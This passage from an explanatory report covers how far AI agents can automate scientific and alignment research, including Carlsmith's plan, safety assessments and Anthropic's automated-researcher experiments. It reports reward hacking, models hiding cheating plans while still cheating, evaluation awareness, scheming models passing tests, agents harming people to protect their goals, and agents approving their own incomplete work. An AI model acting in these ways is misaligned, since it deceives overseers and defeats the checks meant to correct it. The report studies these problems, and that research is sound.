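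Social scientists gave the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and the chance of being true. Bao and colleagues suggest that models imitate the consensus in their training data, and that social science often has none. Slow experiments can't easily explain the low ratings, because the models only had to propose ideas. But the scientists rated only AI-generated ideas, so we don't know whether social scientists would have rated a colleague's ideas just as low.

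Willingness to use the ideas also differed between fields, and medical researchers were the most willing. Senior social scientists accounted for most of this difference. Among junior researchers, willingness did not differ significantly between fields.

Biologists and medical researchers also cared more than social scientists about whether an idea was likely to be true, perhaps because they lose more when an experiment fails. An agent that chose ideas to suit a biologist could therefore seem timid to a sociologist. Yet the fields seem to share much of this judgement. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model on the ratings to predict which of two ideas a scientist had rated as more novel. It was right 69% of the time in biology and 64% in social science, while existing automatic judges did little better than chance. Models trained on a single field were only slightly better than one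 trained on all of them.

This is modest evidence that an agent can learn some of a field's taste from examples, without working in the field. It measures which ideas scientists like, and those may not be the ideas that turn out to be right. The models that proposed the ideas are much less capable than those of late 2026.

Tang and Yang compared AI-generated ideas with later human papers on the same subjects, using the citations of similar papers to estimate each idea's likely impact. The AI-generated ideas scored lower in 11 of 12 fields, averaging 0.387 against 0.492 for the human papers. Mathematics was the only field with no significant difference. The estimate is crude, since it correlates only weakly (0.155) with a paper's own citations, but a shortfall in so many fields suggests a common weakness.

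### Training in one field and testing in another

A more direct way to look for a general skill is to train a model in one field and see whether it improves in others. Developers often do this with reinforcement learning on checkable problems. The results vary enormously:

| Trained on | Tested on | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Various domains (18 models) | The same domains | +2.9 points |
| Various domains (18 models) | Other domains | −3.2 points |
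| Science | Science questions | +27.3 points |
| Science | Logic | +2.3 points |
| Science | Puzzles | +3.6 points |
| Games | Algebra | +21.8% |
| Mathematics | BoxNet, a box-moving puzzle | +6.1 points |

The figures for 18 models come from *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which compared open models before and after such training. Some models differed sharply from the averages, such as a coding model that gained 30 points in its own domain and lost 23 elsewhere. Hu and colleagues also trained copies of one small model on different subjects. Training on mathematics improved coding, and vice versa, but neither reliably improved performance in fields such as law, finance and medicine, where problems have no fixed sequence of logical steps.

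Other studies disagree even about whether training in mathematics improves coding. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that mathematics training improved puzzle-solving but often made coding worse. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that mathematics training brought marginal gains in coding and science, and that larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

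The 27-point gain from science training reported in *When Domains Interact* (2026) should also be read with care, because part of it probably came from the model learning how to answer. The model began at 9.6% on a multiple-choice test where guessing would score about 25%, so it must often have failed to give an answer in a usable form. The best evidence for transfer is the *REASONING GYM* (2025) result that training on games improved algebra, even though the two have little in common on the surface.

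Some of the disagreement may arise because skill transfers to some subjects more than to others. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) finds that models improve at mathematics, coding and science when trained on other subjects, but mostly need direct training to improve at logic, simulation and work with tables. Its explanation is that models have already read a great deal about the first group, and training on any subject helps them use that knowledge. If that is right, a field with little written down would gain less from progress elsewhere, as the unwritten-knowledge view predicts.

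Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other declined. Cheng and colleagues argue that training mainly changes how often a model uses the strategies it already has. In their simplified theory, the model's preferences on a new problem shift according to how closely it resembles the training problems:

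new weight of a strategy = old weight × (its growth factor in training)^overlap

Suppose a model can either calculate or weigh conflicting evidence. During training in mathematics, its use of calculation rises from 50% to 90% (a factor of 1.8) and its use of weighing falls from 50% to 10% (a factor of 0.2). On a medical question, before this training, it calculated 30% of the time and weighed evidence 70% of the time. If the overlap is 0.5, the new weights are 0.3 × √1.8 = 0.40 and 0.7 × √0.2 = 0.31. Scaled to add up to 100%, they become 56% and 44%. The training helps if the question calls for calculation, but if it calls for weighing evidence, the model now picks the right strategy 44% of the time instead of 70%.

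The theory can explain why the same training helps one model and harms another, since models start with different habits. But it is incomplete, because 12.7% of the trained Qwen model's answers used an approach that hadn't appeared in 16 attempts by the original model.

These experiments all used fairly small models, and most trained them on one subject at a time. Leading companies can train much larger models on many subjects together, which should reduce the harm to other skills. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning in mathematics preserves a model's other abilities better than training it to imitate worked solutions, though it does little to improve them.

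### How the predictions did

Agents scored unevenly across fields, which is evidence against the view that research skill is general. Typical agents matched three times as many papers in one domain as in another, models ranked differently in different areas of biology, and training in one subject often failed to help in others. The agents' failures fit the view better, because agents were too easily satisfied with their own work in every field where researchers examined it closely.

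The unwritten-knowledge view correctly predicted that scores would be uneven and that skill would transfer inconsistently between fields. But its supporters should have expected much better results in AI research than those in the two case studies.

The checkability view has the most support, though not by much. Agents matched many published results when they could see a score, but failed at open-ended questions even in the field they know best. However, the view doesn't explain the spread in NatureBench, where a program marked every task, unless some of the published results were easier to match. The slowest-step view doesn't explain that spread either, but it is mainly a claim about how long research takes, so tests that leave out the waiting aren't evidence for or against it.

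When a field's results are hard to check and its researchers rely on unwritten knowledge, these data don't show which problem limits agents. Social scientists may have disliked AI's ideas because the ideas are hard to test, or because the models lacked a sense of what researchers in the field find interesting. The data also don't show whether checkability is a lasting property of fields or a result of one general weakness in agents. If agents do badly without a score because they are poor at checking their own work, a model that learned to check its work could improve in every field at once.

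## Is alignment research one kind of work or several?

A model that learned to check its own work would help some parts of alignment research more than others, because the field includes both engineering and philosophy. One researcher might spend a month reducing how often a model cheats on programming tests, while another works out what it would mean for a system much smarter than its makers to accept their corrections. If agents made the first job ten times faster and the second no faster, alignment research would speed up unevenly, and an average would hide the fact that the second job hadn't sped up.

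### Three kinds of work

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people judge whether it is any good.

Progress on some alignment work can be measured with a score, and Carlsmith calls this work "number go up". Reducing cheating is one example. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks. A researcher or an agent can change the training, run the same tasks again and see whether the figure has fallen. Agents have had some success with problems like this, though *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) acknowledges that its results may not carry over to open-ended, hard-to-supervise research.

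Other work is like ordinary science, where people ask whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. For example, Baker and co-authors tested in 2025 whether penalising a model for bad intentions in its written reasoning makes it behave better. The model stopped writing down its plans to cheat but went on cheating. A score that counted only the written plans would have shown a success, so someone had to suspect that it was misleading and measure the cheating separately, but other researchers could then repeat the experiment.

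The third kind, conceptual research, is work that people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. One task is to define *corrigibility*, roughly a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Suppose a system never resists correction but is so persuasive that nobody wants to correct it. An experiment could measure how persuasive it is, but couldn't settle whether we should call it corrigible. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) lists this among the questions that alignment researchers, unlike capabilities researchers, have to answer.

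The first two kinds together make up empirical alignment research, whose results people can test on existing models. The division depends on what tests are available, so hard thinking alone doesn't make research conceptual. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance, but Carlsmith wouldn't count it as conceptual research, because it made predictions that others could check. Work can move from one kind to another. When Geoffrey Irving and co-authors proposed in 2018 that two AIs could debate while a human judged, they could try the idea only in toy experiments, but researchers can now test it on capable models.

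Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about agents doing empirical alignment research, because people have a good record of judging work in fields with experiments or formal proofs. Alignment researchers can also look inside a model and rerun it at will, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. Their experiments often need less computing power than capabilities research, though this would change if they had to train large models from scratch to find the source of bad behaviour. He is much less confident about conceptual work, because philosophers and political thinkers have argued over many of the same questions for centuries and rarely agree on the answers, even though they often agree on which arguments are good.

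### From experiments to arguments

Carlsmith proposes automating empirical alignment research first and using it to automate the rest. The goal is an AI that safely does every kind of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build one without major conceptual advances, much as they could build an AI physicist without first making discoveries in physics. But they need a reliable way to judge conceptual work, and his main point is that they can use experiments to test methods of judging it, even when they can't test the work itself.

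One set of methods is *scalable oversight*, in which AI helps people evaluate work they couldn't evaluate well alone. To test one of these methods, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists from other specialities would then try to reach those results using the model and the oversight method, such as a debate between two copies of the model. If they succeed, the method works at least for string theory. To get closer to conceptual research, an experimenter could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether the method helps them catch the mistakes. Agents could run huge numbers of these experiments and propose new methods to try.

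Researchers can also study how a model's skills generalise to harder problems. If people can mark problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. A good result gives them some reason to trust the model on level 3. Another approach is to examine a model's internal workings for signs of what it is trying to do.

All of this assumes that success on problems with known answers carries over to problems without them. An oversight method could catch every mistake that experimenters know how to plant and still miss kinds that nobody has thought of. Training in mathematics improved small models at some subjects but not others, so success at level 2 may be weak evidence of success at level 3 if the harder problems need a different skill.

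Early results are discouraging. Jan Leike of Anthropic reports in *Alignment is not solved* that his team made little progress on hard tasks without clear criteria, although its oversight research focused on them for much of 2025. The team's best guess is that the tasks it had answers for didn't benefit from reasoning. If so, the failure came partly from the choice of tasks, and other tasks might give a better result. Carlsmith also imagines far more of this research than a human team could do in a year.

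Some conceptual problems are hidden in empirical research. In the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, one reader describes looking up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb the chemicals they release and finding figures of about 1 and 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would probably give the same two figures. The reader thinks one experiment measured something else, and Carlsmith takes this to mean that the chemical left the gap between the cells before they reabsorbed it. Noticing such a mistake takes conceptual insight, and the reader expects that some alignment experiments also fail to measure what researchers think they do.

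Carlsmith replied that once someone had suggested this explanation, an experiment could test it. The reader answered that this only helps with flaws the AI points out. If it reports that a paper is missing nothing, there is no specific claim to test. The worry is realistic, since agents in the study by Lee and colleagues approved their own incomplete work. But Carlsmith pointed out that anyone who asks a model for a better network design has the same problem, so the problem should slow capabilities research too, and companies have strong commercial reasons to solve it. The reader roughly agreed. The objection is therefore a reason to expect less from research agents in general, but only a weak reason to expect alignment to fall behind.

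A more specific problem for alignment is *scheming*, where an AI secretly pursues a goal of its own. Carlsmith first makes his argument for models that don't scheme. He agrees that scheming would make his plan much harder to carry out, because a schemer could behave well in exactly the experiments the plan relies on. Models can already often tell when they are being tested. Lermen cites an Anthropic report on Claude Mythos Preview, in which probes of the model's internal state found signs that it recognised a test in 29% of transcripts, although it mentioned this in only about 1%. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish models in normal use from models deliberately trained to be misaligned. This was a failure of empirical alignment research, which should be the easiest part of alignment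 research to automate.

### Fuzzy tasks and the overall safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue that automated alignment research could go badly wrong even if no model is scheming. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, which lack clear criteria of success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, people reliably recognise a picture of a bus, even though nobody can fully specify what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the fuzzy tasks where people make systematic errors, such as deciding what a body of experiments implies about a new kind of system.

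They imagine a series of AI systems, each of which helps people study the next. Before anyone deploys the next system, the researchers produce an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of how likely it is to be scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the new system goes into use and helps to assess its own successor. The assessment could fail in two ways:

- Individual results may be wrong. Researchers can't directly measure whether a powerful system would misbehave when it mattered, so they rely on substitutes such as honesty tests. They may misjudge what a good score on the substitute means.
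- The results may be right but people may combine them badly. This happens when several pieces of evidence depend on the same doubtful assumption and someone counts them as independent.

Bowkis and colleagues illustrate the second problem with ten papers that each give evidence that the next model isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models acquire their character, and that theory is false, they could all be misleading.

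Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that the new model is scheming. An honest model always passes the test in each paper. A schemer passes half the time if the theory behind the test is right, and always passes if the theory is wrong, which has a 10% chance. A schemer therefore passes any one test with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55.

If each paper relied on a separate theory, the chance that a schemer passed all ten tests would be:

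0.55¹⁰ ≈ 0.0025

If all ten rely on the same theory, the chance is much higher:

0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.101

Here is the remaining risk that a model which has passed every test is scheming:

| Papers, all with passing results | Separate theories | One shared theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.06% (1 in 1,600) | 2.5% (1 in 41) |
| 20 | 0.00016% (1 in 620,000) | 2.4% (1 in 41) |

Someone who treated the ten papers as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 40, even if every paper reported its own uncertainty correctly. Ten more papers based on the same theory would make almost no difference. Testing the theory, or using a method that doesn't depend on it, would help far more.

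Dependencies in real evidence are harder to identify. Research agents may share weights and training data, human reviewers share biases, and whole fields share methods. Results can also be dependent as a group even when every pair is independent. For example, if you toss two fair coins, knowing the first result tells you nothing about the second or about whether the two match, but any two of these facts determine the third. Dependencies can also change suddenly if a new model gains an ability that many papers had assumed it lacked. In the LessWrong replies to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, one reader compares this to the pricing of mortgage investments before 2008. Analysts had used data from years when house prices only rose to estimate how likely loans were to fail together, so their models went wrong at the same time when prices fell.

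Another reader doubts that people would become so overconfident, because they would know that agents produce a lot of unreliable work and would discount it. A million AI-written papers might then change their minds only as much as a few thousand human ones, and the main harm would be wasted effort. This is plausible, but discounting every paper doesn't correct for an assumption the papers share. Suppose a cautious reader of the invented papers assumes that a schemer would pass each test 80% of the time instead of 55%, but still treats the papers as independent. The reader's estimate of the risk would be about right after ten papers, at 2.6%, but after twenty it would be 0.3%, about an eighth of what it should be.

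### Why automated errors may be harder to spot

Human researchers also make mistakes on fuzzy tasks and rely on shared assumptions, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that errors in automated research would be harder to find.

The first is that developers train models partly on human approval, which removes only the mistakes reviewers notice. More training of this kind could make the remaining mistakes harder to see. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. This error would be easy to fix, but models can detect much subtler clues.

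Another reason is that copies of one model are more alike than any group of human scientists, so they are more likely to make the same mistake. They also produce far more work, which creates more chances for hidden connections between results and leaves reviewers less time for each result. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents could write about a trillion tokens a day, while 1,000 people reading full-time could read roughly 100 million words in that time. Much of the agents' text would be intermediate reasoning that nobody needs to read in full, but people already see only a tiny sample of what agents do. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of them.

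The last reason is that a solution for very powerful systems might rest on arguments that people can't follow. This is more speculative than the other four, since nobody has seen such an argument. It also matters less to Carlsmith's plan, which at first only needs an AI about as good as the best human researchers. Leike similarly argues that people should be able to understand the work of a human-level alignment researcher because it is in their own field.

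A reader who works on verifying physical AI systems thinks the problem is narrower than Bowkis and colleagues suggest. Engineers in that field have methods for measuring how many of the relevant situations their tests cover and for finding ones they forgot. Measuring coverage would replace part of a fuzzy judgement with a number. The reader grants that these methods don't solve the problem of correlated evidence, and that they are least useful where a system behaves differently because someone is measuring it.

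### Two remedies and their gaps

Bowkis and colleagues want to train agents to do fuzzy tasks reliably, but rewarding only the answers people approve of would teach agents to repeat people's mistakes. They therefore consider two alternatives, which are also central to Carlsmith's plan.

One approach is to train an agent on an easier task and hope the skill carries over to a harder one. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests before being asked to design new ones. But the training is only as good as the existing tests. If they fail to measure honesty, the agent learns to predict something else, and people who can't judge the harder task won't find out.

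The other is scalable oversight, which often works by splitting a hard judgement into smaller ones that people then have to recombine. Some of the smaller judgements will still be fuzzy, such as how much we can learn about one model from an experiment on another. A single faulty step can settle a debate about a deductive argument, but a safety assessment combines many uncertain results that depend on each other, and existing methods have no good way of combining them.

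Bowkis and colleagues suggest several experiments. One group could use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another group uses agents to try to find them. Researchers could test agents directly on predicting sets of related events, where treating the events as independent gives the wrong answer. They could also have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and score these by how well a second agent can use them to predict the conclusions of the original work. People would then have less to check and fewer results to combine.

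Most of these are empirical projects with a measurable outcome, so agents could do much of the work. That supports Carlsmith's claim that automating experiments would help with the harder parts. But a method would be scored on exercises where somebody knew the answer, and people would still have to decide whether to trust it in a real assessment.

### Tests that are too dangerous to run

In most sciences, researchers can make many bad judgements and still progress, because later experiments expose the mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led physicists to abandon the idea. Griffin (2026) argues in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that alignment may lack this kind of correction because its most informative tests are unsafe.

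More direct tests are often less safe. A drug developer can safely test a compound on cells in a dish, but the cells may respond differently from a patient. Giving it to a patient is more informative, but if the drug is harmful, the patient may die. Griffin compares three ways to train an AI to make money. The AI could trade with imaginary funds, trade with real funds, or try to raise a company's value by any legal means. Each is more direct and riskier than the one before, but even a disastrous attempt at the third might only ruin the company, and the developer could learn from it.

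Griffin claims that researchers can usually get feedback on capabilities research without causing a catastrophe. An idea may be hard to assess in advance, but if it works, models eventually score better on benchmarks. The most direct test of an alignment method would be to give a very powerful system a real chance to take control and see what it does. If the method has failed, there may be no second attempt. Griffin doesn't claim that capabilities research is safe, since it could produce the dangerous system in the first place.

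This problem is separate from fuzziness. Everyone might agree afterwards that a system had seized control, but that result, though easy to check, would be no use for improving the method. Philosophers who can't agree on what corrigibility means, by contrast, can argue about it safely but may never find out who is right.

Carlsmith agrees that nobody can safely run the final test, but he doesn't think this rules out learning from experiments. We often make confident predictions about situations we haven't observed. For example, you can know a friend well enough to be sure he won't stab you before you hand him a kitchen knife. But you have seen how your friend treats people he could hurt, and other people are broadly similar to him. The analogy is weaker for a new AI system with much greater abilities, because it could differ from earlier systems in ways that matter.

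How much it differs depends partly on how quickly AI improves, which Griffin considers one of the main points of disagreement. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, researchers can test and adjust their methods on systems too weak to do serious damage. A reader of Griffin's note observes that progress has been rapid but continuous, with smaller gaps between models because companies release them more often. Leike also expects a continuous transition to an automated alignment researcher, which would let safeguards develop along with the models. He has some evidence that simple corrections work. His team added training data aimed at one kind of misbehaviour, in which models acting as agents harmed people's interests to protect themselves or their goals. The rate of this misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests fell to almost zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

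Gradual progress makes the problem easier but doesn't remove it. A system that would seize control only if it expected to succeed might behave perfectly through many small improvements, then make its attempt once it had a real opportunity. More steps also mean more assessments. If each of ten successive systems has an independent 2.5% chance of passing its assessment while scheming, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. Twenty steps with half the risk each would give almost the same total. Smaller steps are safer only if the risk per step falls by a larger factor than the number of steps rises, or if people catch a bad system while it is still weak enough to stop.

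### Institutions as the slowest step

Even perfect research would need someone to act on it. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that institutions limit automated alignment research more than intelligence does. It disputes the assumption that alignment research mainly lacks ability, so that smarter AI would produce more of it just as the risks grew. Some forecasters have concluded from this assumption that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper says they overlook how much useful research depends on building institutional capacity.

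This is a version of the slowest-step view. Suppose agents discover in a week that a company's training method has a serious flaw. Someone still has to decide whether to believe them, whether to pay for retraining, and whether to delay a product while competitors release theirs. Pistillo and colleagues find that people still make the most consequential decisions in AI research, such as whether to deploy a model. A company that entered a critical six-month period without a way to make these decisions could spend much of it creating one. Carlsmith also lists practical reasons automated alignment research might fail, including too little time, computing power, staff or attention from leaders.

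It is harder to show that institutions are the *main* limit. Leike's team belonged to a well-funded company and spent much of a year on fuzzy tasks, but didn't find a method that worked. More capable researchers, human or artificial, might have found one. Institutions seem more likely to be the main limit on empirical work, where agents already produce results faster than people can review them, than on conceptual questions that nobody has answered convincingly.

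### What can a young field pass on?

Alignment research has little of the long apprenticeship that Polanyi and Collins described in older sciences. Carlsmith points out that because the field is young, it has few examples of good work to train a model on and few experts to give feedback. Those experts also disagree about which work is good, so developers who set out to match the best of them must first decide who the best are. Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, who complained that people had spent ten years unable to decide whether to believe Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano.

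Some of the field's unwritten knowledge should still be fairly easy to pass on. When Leike's team found that Claude Opus 4.5 was often aware of being tested, they traced much of this awareness to one set of training data and removed that data. The next team could use that lesson as soon as someone wrote it down. Collins would call this relational knowledge, and alignment researchers are well placed to record it because most of their experiments run on computers that can log every step.

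Judgement about which ideas to pursue is harder to record. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), both optimists and sceptics distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two interviewees thought AI could easily produce plenty of ideas, and the difficulty was telling good ones from bad. Leike is less worried, because decisions that depend on taste take up only a small part of his team's time. If they took 5% and agents did everything else instantly, the work would go 20 times faster by Amdahl's formula. He also suggests letting agents try many ideas and keeping the most interesting findings, though someone would have to judge which findings were interesting.

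Models have already learned some of this taste. Since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's models have passed the brainstorming interview that its alignment team gives to job candidates. But the interview measures what one team considers a good idea, and a model trained on that team's judgements would learn its blind spots too. Another reader of Carlsmith's essay argues that bad scientific ideas die out because the evidence against them eventually becomes too strong to ignore, whereas bad philosophical ideas can last forever. If bad ideas can also last in conceptual alignment research, its experts may pass some on to agents, and neither group would have a good way to tell.

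Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that would show how much of this knowledge is missing from the written record. Researchers would give an agent the documents, code and meeting notes from the first part of a finished project, then compare the agent's next steps with the human team's. If agents did much better with the meeting notes than without them, other groups would have good reason to start keeping theirs.

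## What automated alignment researchers have achieved

In 2026 Anthropic twice gave agents alignment problems and let them work for days with little help. Both times it chose problems that a program could score, so the experiments test the part of alignment research that Carlsmith expected to be easiest to automate.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may eventually have to supervise AI systems that are better at the work than they are. Researchers can't study that situation directly, so in 2023 Collin Burns and co-authors at OpenAI proposed simulating it with *weak-to-strong supervision*. A small model stands in for the human supervisor, and a larger one for the more capable system. The small model labels a set of examples, getting many of them wrong, and researchers train the larger model on those labels. The larger model may learn to copy the small model's mistakes, but it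 often outperforms the small model because it has already learned a lot about the task and the labels mainly train it to use what it has learned.

The usual score is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the student's score after training on correct answers. Suppose that 60% of the time, a teacher can tell which of two chatbot replies people prefer, and that the student would score 80% after training on correct answers. If the student scores 65% after training on the teacher's labels, the PGR is 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a negative PGR means it is worse.

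In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The main task was the one in the example, choosing the better of two chat replies. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. Both are tiny by current standards, so each training run took under two hours. Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. EleutherAI, a research group that studies open models, had already tried several changes to weak-to-strong training, and most of them didn't help.

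The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own workspace. They shared a forum for findings and a store of code. They didn't have the correct answers, but they could send predictions to a server that returned a PGR. Each agent got a different, deliberately vague suggestion about where to start, such as looking inside the model or giving some examples more weight. After that, they chose their own ideas and experiments.

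After five days and 800 hours of combined work, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97. In the invented example, their student would be right 79.4% of the time, compared with 64.6% for a student trained with the researchers' best method. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid human researchers in its later study, the same money would buy 120 hours of human work, or seven and a half working days for two people. By this rough estimate, the agents cost about as much as the researchers they outperformed, not counting the researchers' computing costs.

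The comparison isn't entirely fair to the researchers, who were tuning existing methods while the agents could try anything. The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked and learn about the test from each score. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect let the agents practice on the test set, so 0.97 probably overstates how good the methods are.

How well the agents did also depended on how people organised them. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the experiment, reports that agents without separate starting points soon settled on similar ideas, though they still scored almost three times as high as the researchers. Agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps. When they planned for themselves, they ran quick, small experiments to test whether an idea was promising before committing to full training.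 In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, small tests led agents to give up on good hypotheses too early. That was probably less of a danger in Anthropic's experiment, because the agents could soon see from a score whether a change of direction had helped.

### Starting with the labels the teacher is sure of

Some of the agents' methods are simple. One relies on the idea that a weak teacher makes fewer mistakes when it is confident. Suppose the teacher, a small model, labels 1,000 pairs of replies and gets 700 right. Of the 500 labels it is most confident about, 425 are right, compared with 275 of the other 500. The method first trains the student on the confident half for two passes, so that it learns the general pattern from labels that are 85% correct. It then trains the student on all 1,000 pairs for three passes, making smaller adjustments, so that the student can learn from the harder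 examples without losing what it learned first.

This method reached a PGR of 0.68, about three times the researchers' best. One of the researchers' own methods also trained on confident labels, so the agents mainly added a step that goes back to the rest of the data instead of discarding it. Wen and colleagues found that understanding and checking the agents' ideas took them far less time than coming up with the ideas would have. They warn that this may change if agents optimise only for a score, since nothing would then reward methods that people can understand.

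### How far the methods travelled

Wen and colleagues tested whether two of the agents' methods, developed on chat replies, also worked for judging solutions to mathematics problems and pieces of code. They adjusted settings but didn't change the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The coding score was still about twice the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made performance worse in coding. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much weaker for code.

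Anthropic also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, with the systems it uses to train its products. The gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise.

The reason becomes clearer from how that method works. It treats each of the teacher's labels as an unreliable report and combines it with the strong model's own opinion. Suppose the strong model gives a 70% chance that reply A is better. The teacher picks B, and on pairs like this one the teacher is right 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is better is:

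(0.7 × 0.4) ÷ (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.61

The method therefore trains the student on a label that leans towards A, overruling the teacher. But if the strong model has no preference and starts at 50%, the same calculation gives 0.40 for A, which just repeats the teacher's label. Wen and colleagues report roughly this problem with the production data, because the model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. They had asked it to answer with a single letter, and they suspect its preferences would have been stronger if it had reasoned first.

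The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the results "vanished in production". That is fair for the method Anthropic tried in production, but the company's two accounts differ on which method that was. Anthropic's announcement describes it as the agents' most effective method, while the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat data. If the technical report is right, the production trial provides little evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

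Wen and colleagues think the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they worked with. The agents were optimising one score for one task and one pair of models, so a trick that worked only there counted as much as a general discovery. The agents may also have discarded good ideas because the models were small. Methods that depend on reinforcement learning, or on a model learning from examples in its prompt, mostly failed on these models but might work on more capable ones. Wen and colleagues suggest having agents work on several datasets at once and people then test the results on new ones.

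### Ten kinds of misbehaviour

The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), came closer to this. It had agents train misbehaviour out of small open models. For each of ten problems, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, starting from a survey of earlier research that other agents had compiled. An agent proposed a method, described it in writing before seeing any results, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, and received its scores. Agents could not train on the test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and another copy of Claude read their code to enforce these rules.

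Each problem had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the safety gap a method closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

They combined the shares using a geometric mean, so an agent couldn't score well by improving on only the easiest benchmark. If a method closes 80%, 50% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 47%, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 34%. If it closes none of the gap on one benchmark, the geometric mean is zero.

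The best method for each problem closed between 26% and 96% of the gap:

| Problem | What the model does wrong | Safety gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
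| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
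| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The order doesn't reliably show which problems are hardest, because the benchmarks differed and the ten problems were spread over five models. Monitors found cheating attempts in 2.4% of the agents' transcripts, and none of the winning methods came from those transcripts.

These methods generalised better than the ones from April. Chen and colleagues withheld one benchmark for each problem, and the agents' leading method beat the untrained model on all ten. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The researchers then used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents a scenario and talks to the model being tested, trying to provoke the misbehaviour. The trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison.

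But the improvement was sometimes much smaller in these conversations than on the benchmarks. The winning method for reducing deception closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. In Petri, it lowered the model's dishonesty score from 7.5 to 5.7 on a scale where 1 is best, a little over a quarter of the possible improvement. The benchmarks were a good guide for prompt injection, where the score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, about 86% of the possible improvement.

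Anthropic's summary of the study says that the fixes didn't degrade the models' capabilities, but the full report shows that scores for following instructions fell after the training for all ten problems, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The automatic check rejected a method only if the drop was clearly larger than noise, and with so few test questions it could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. Another version of the report, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, leaves "reliably" out of the title and says only that the methods "largely" preserve general capability.

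### Against 28 researchers

To compare the agents with people, Anthropic paid 28 researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten problems. The researchers had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 ideas in all. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

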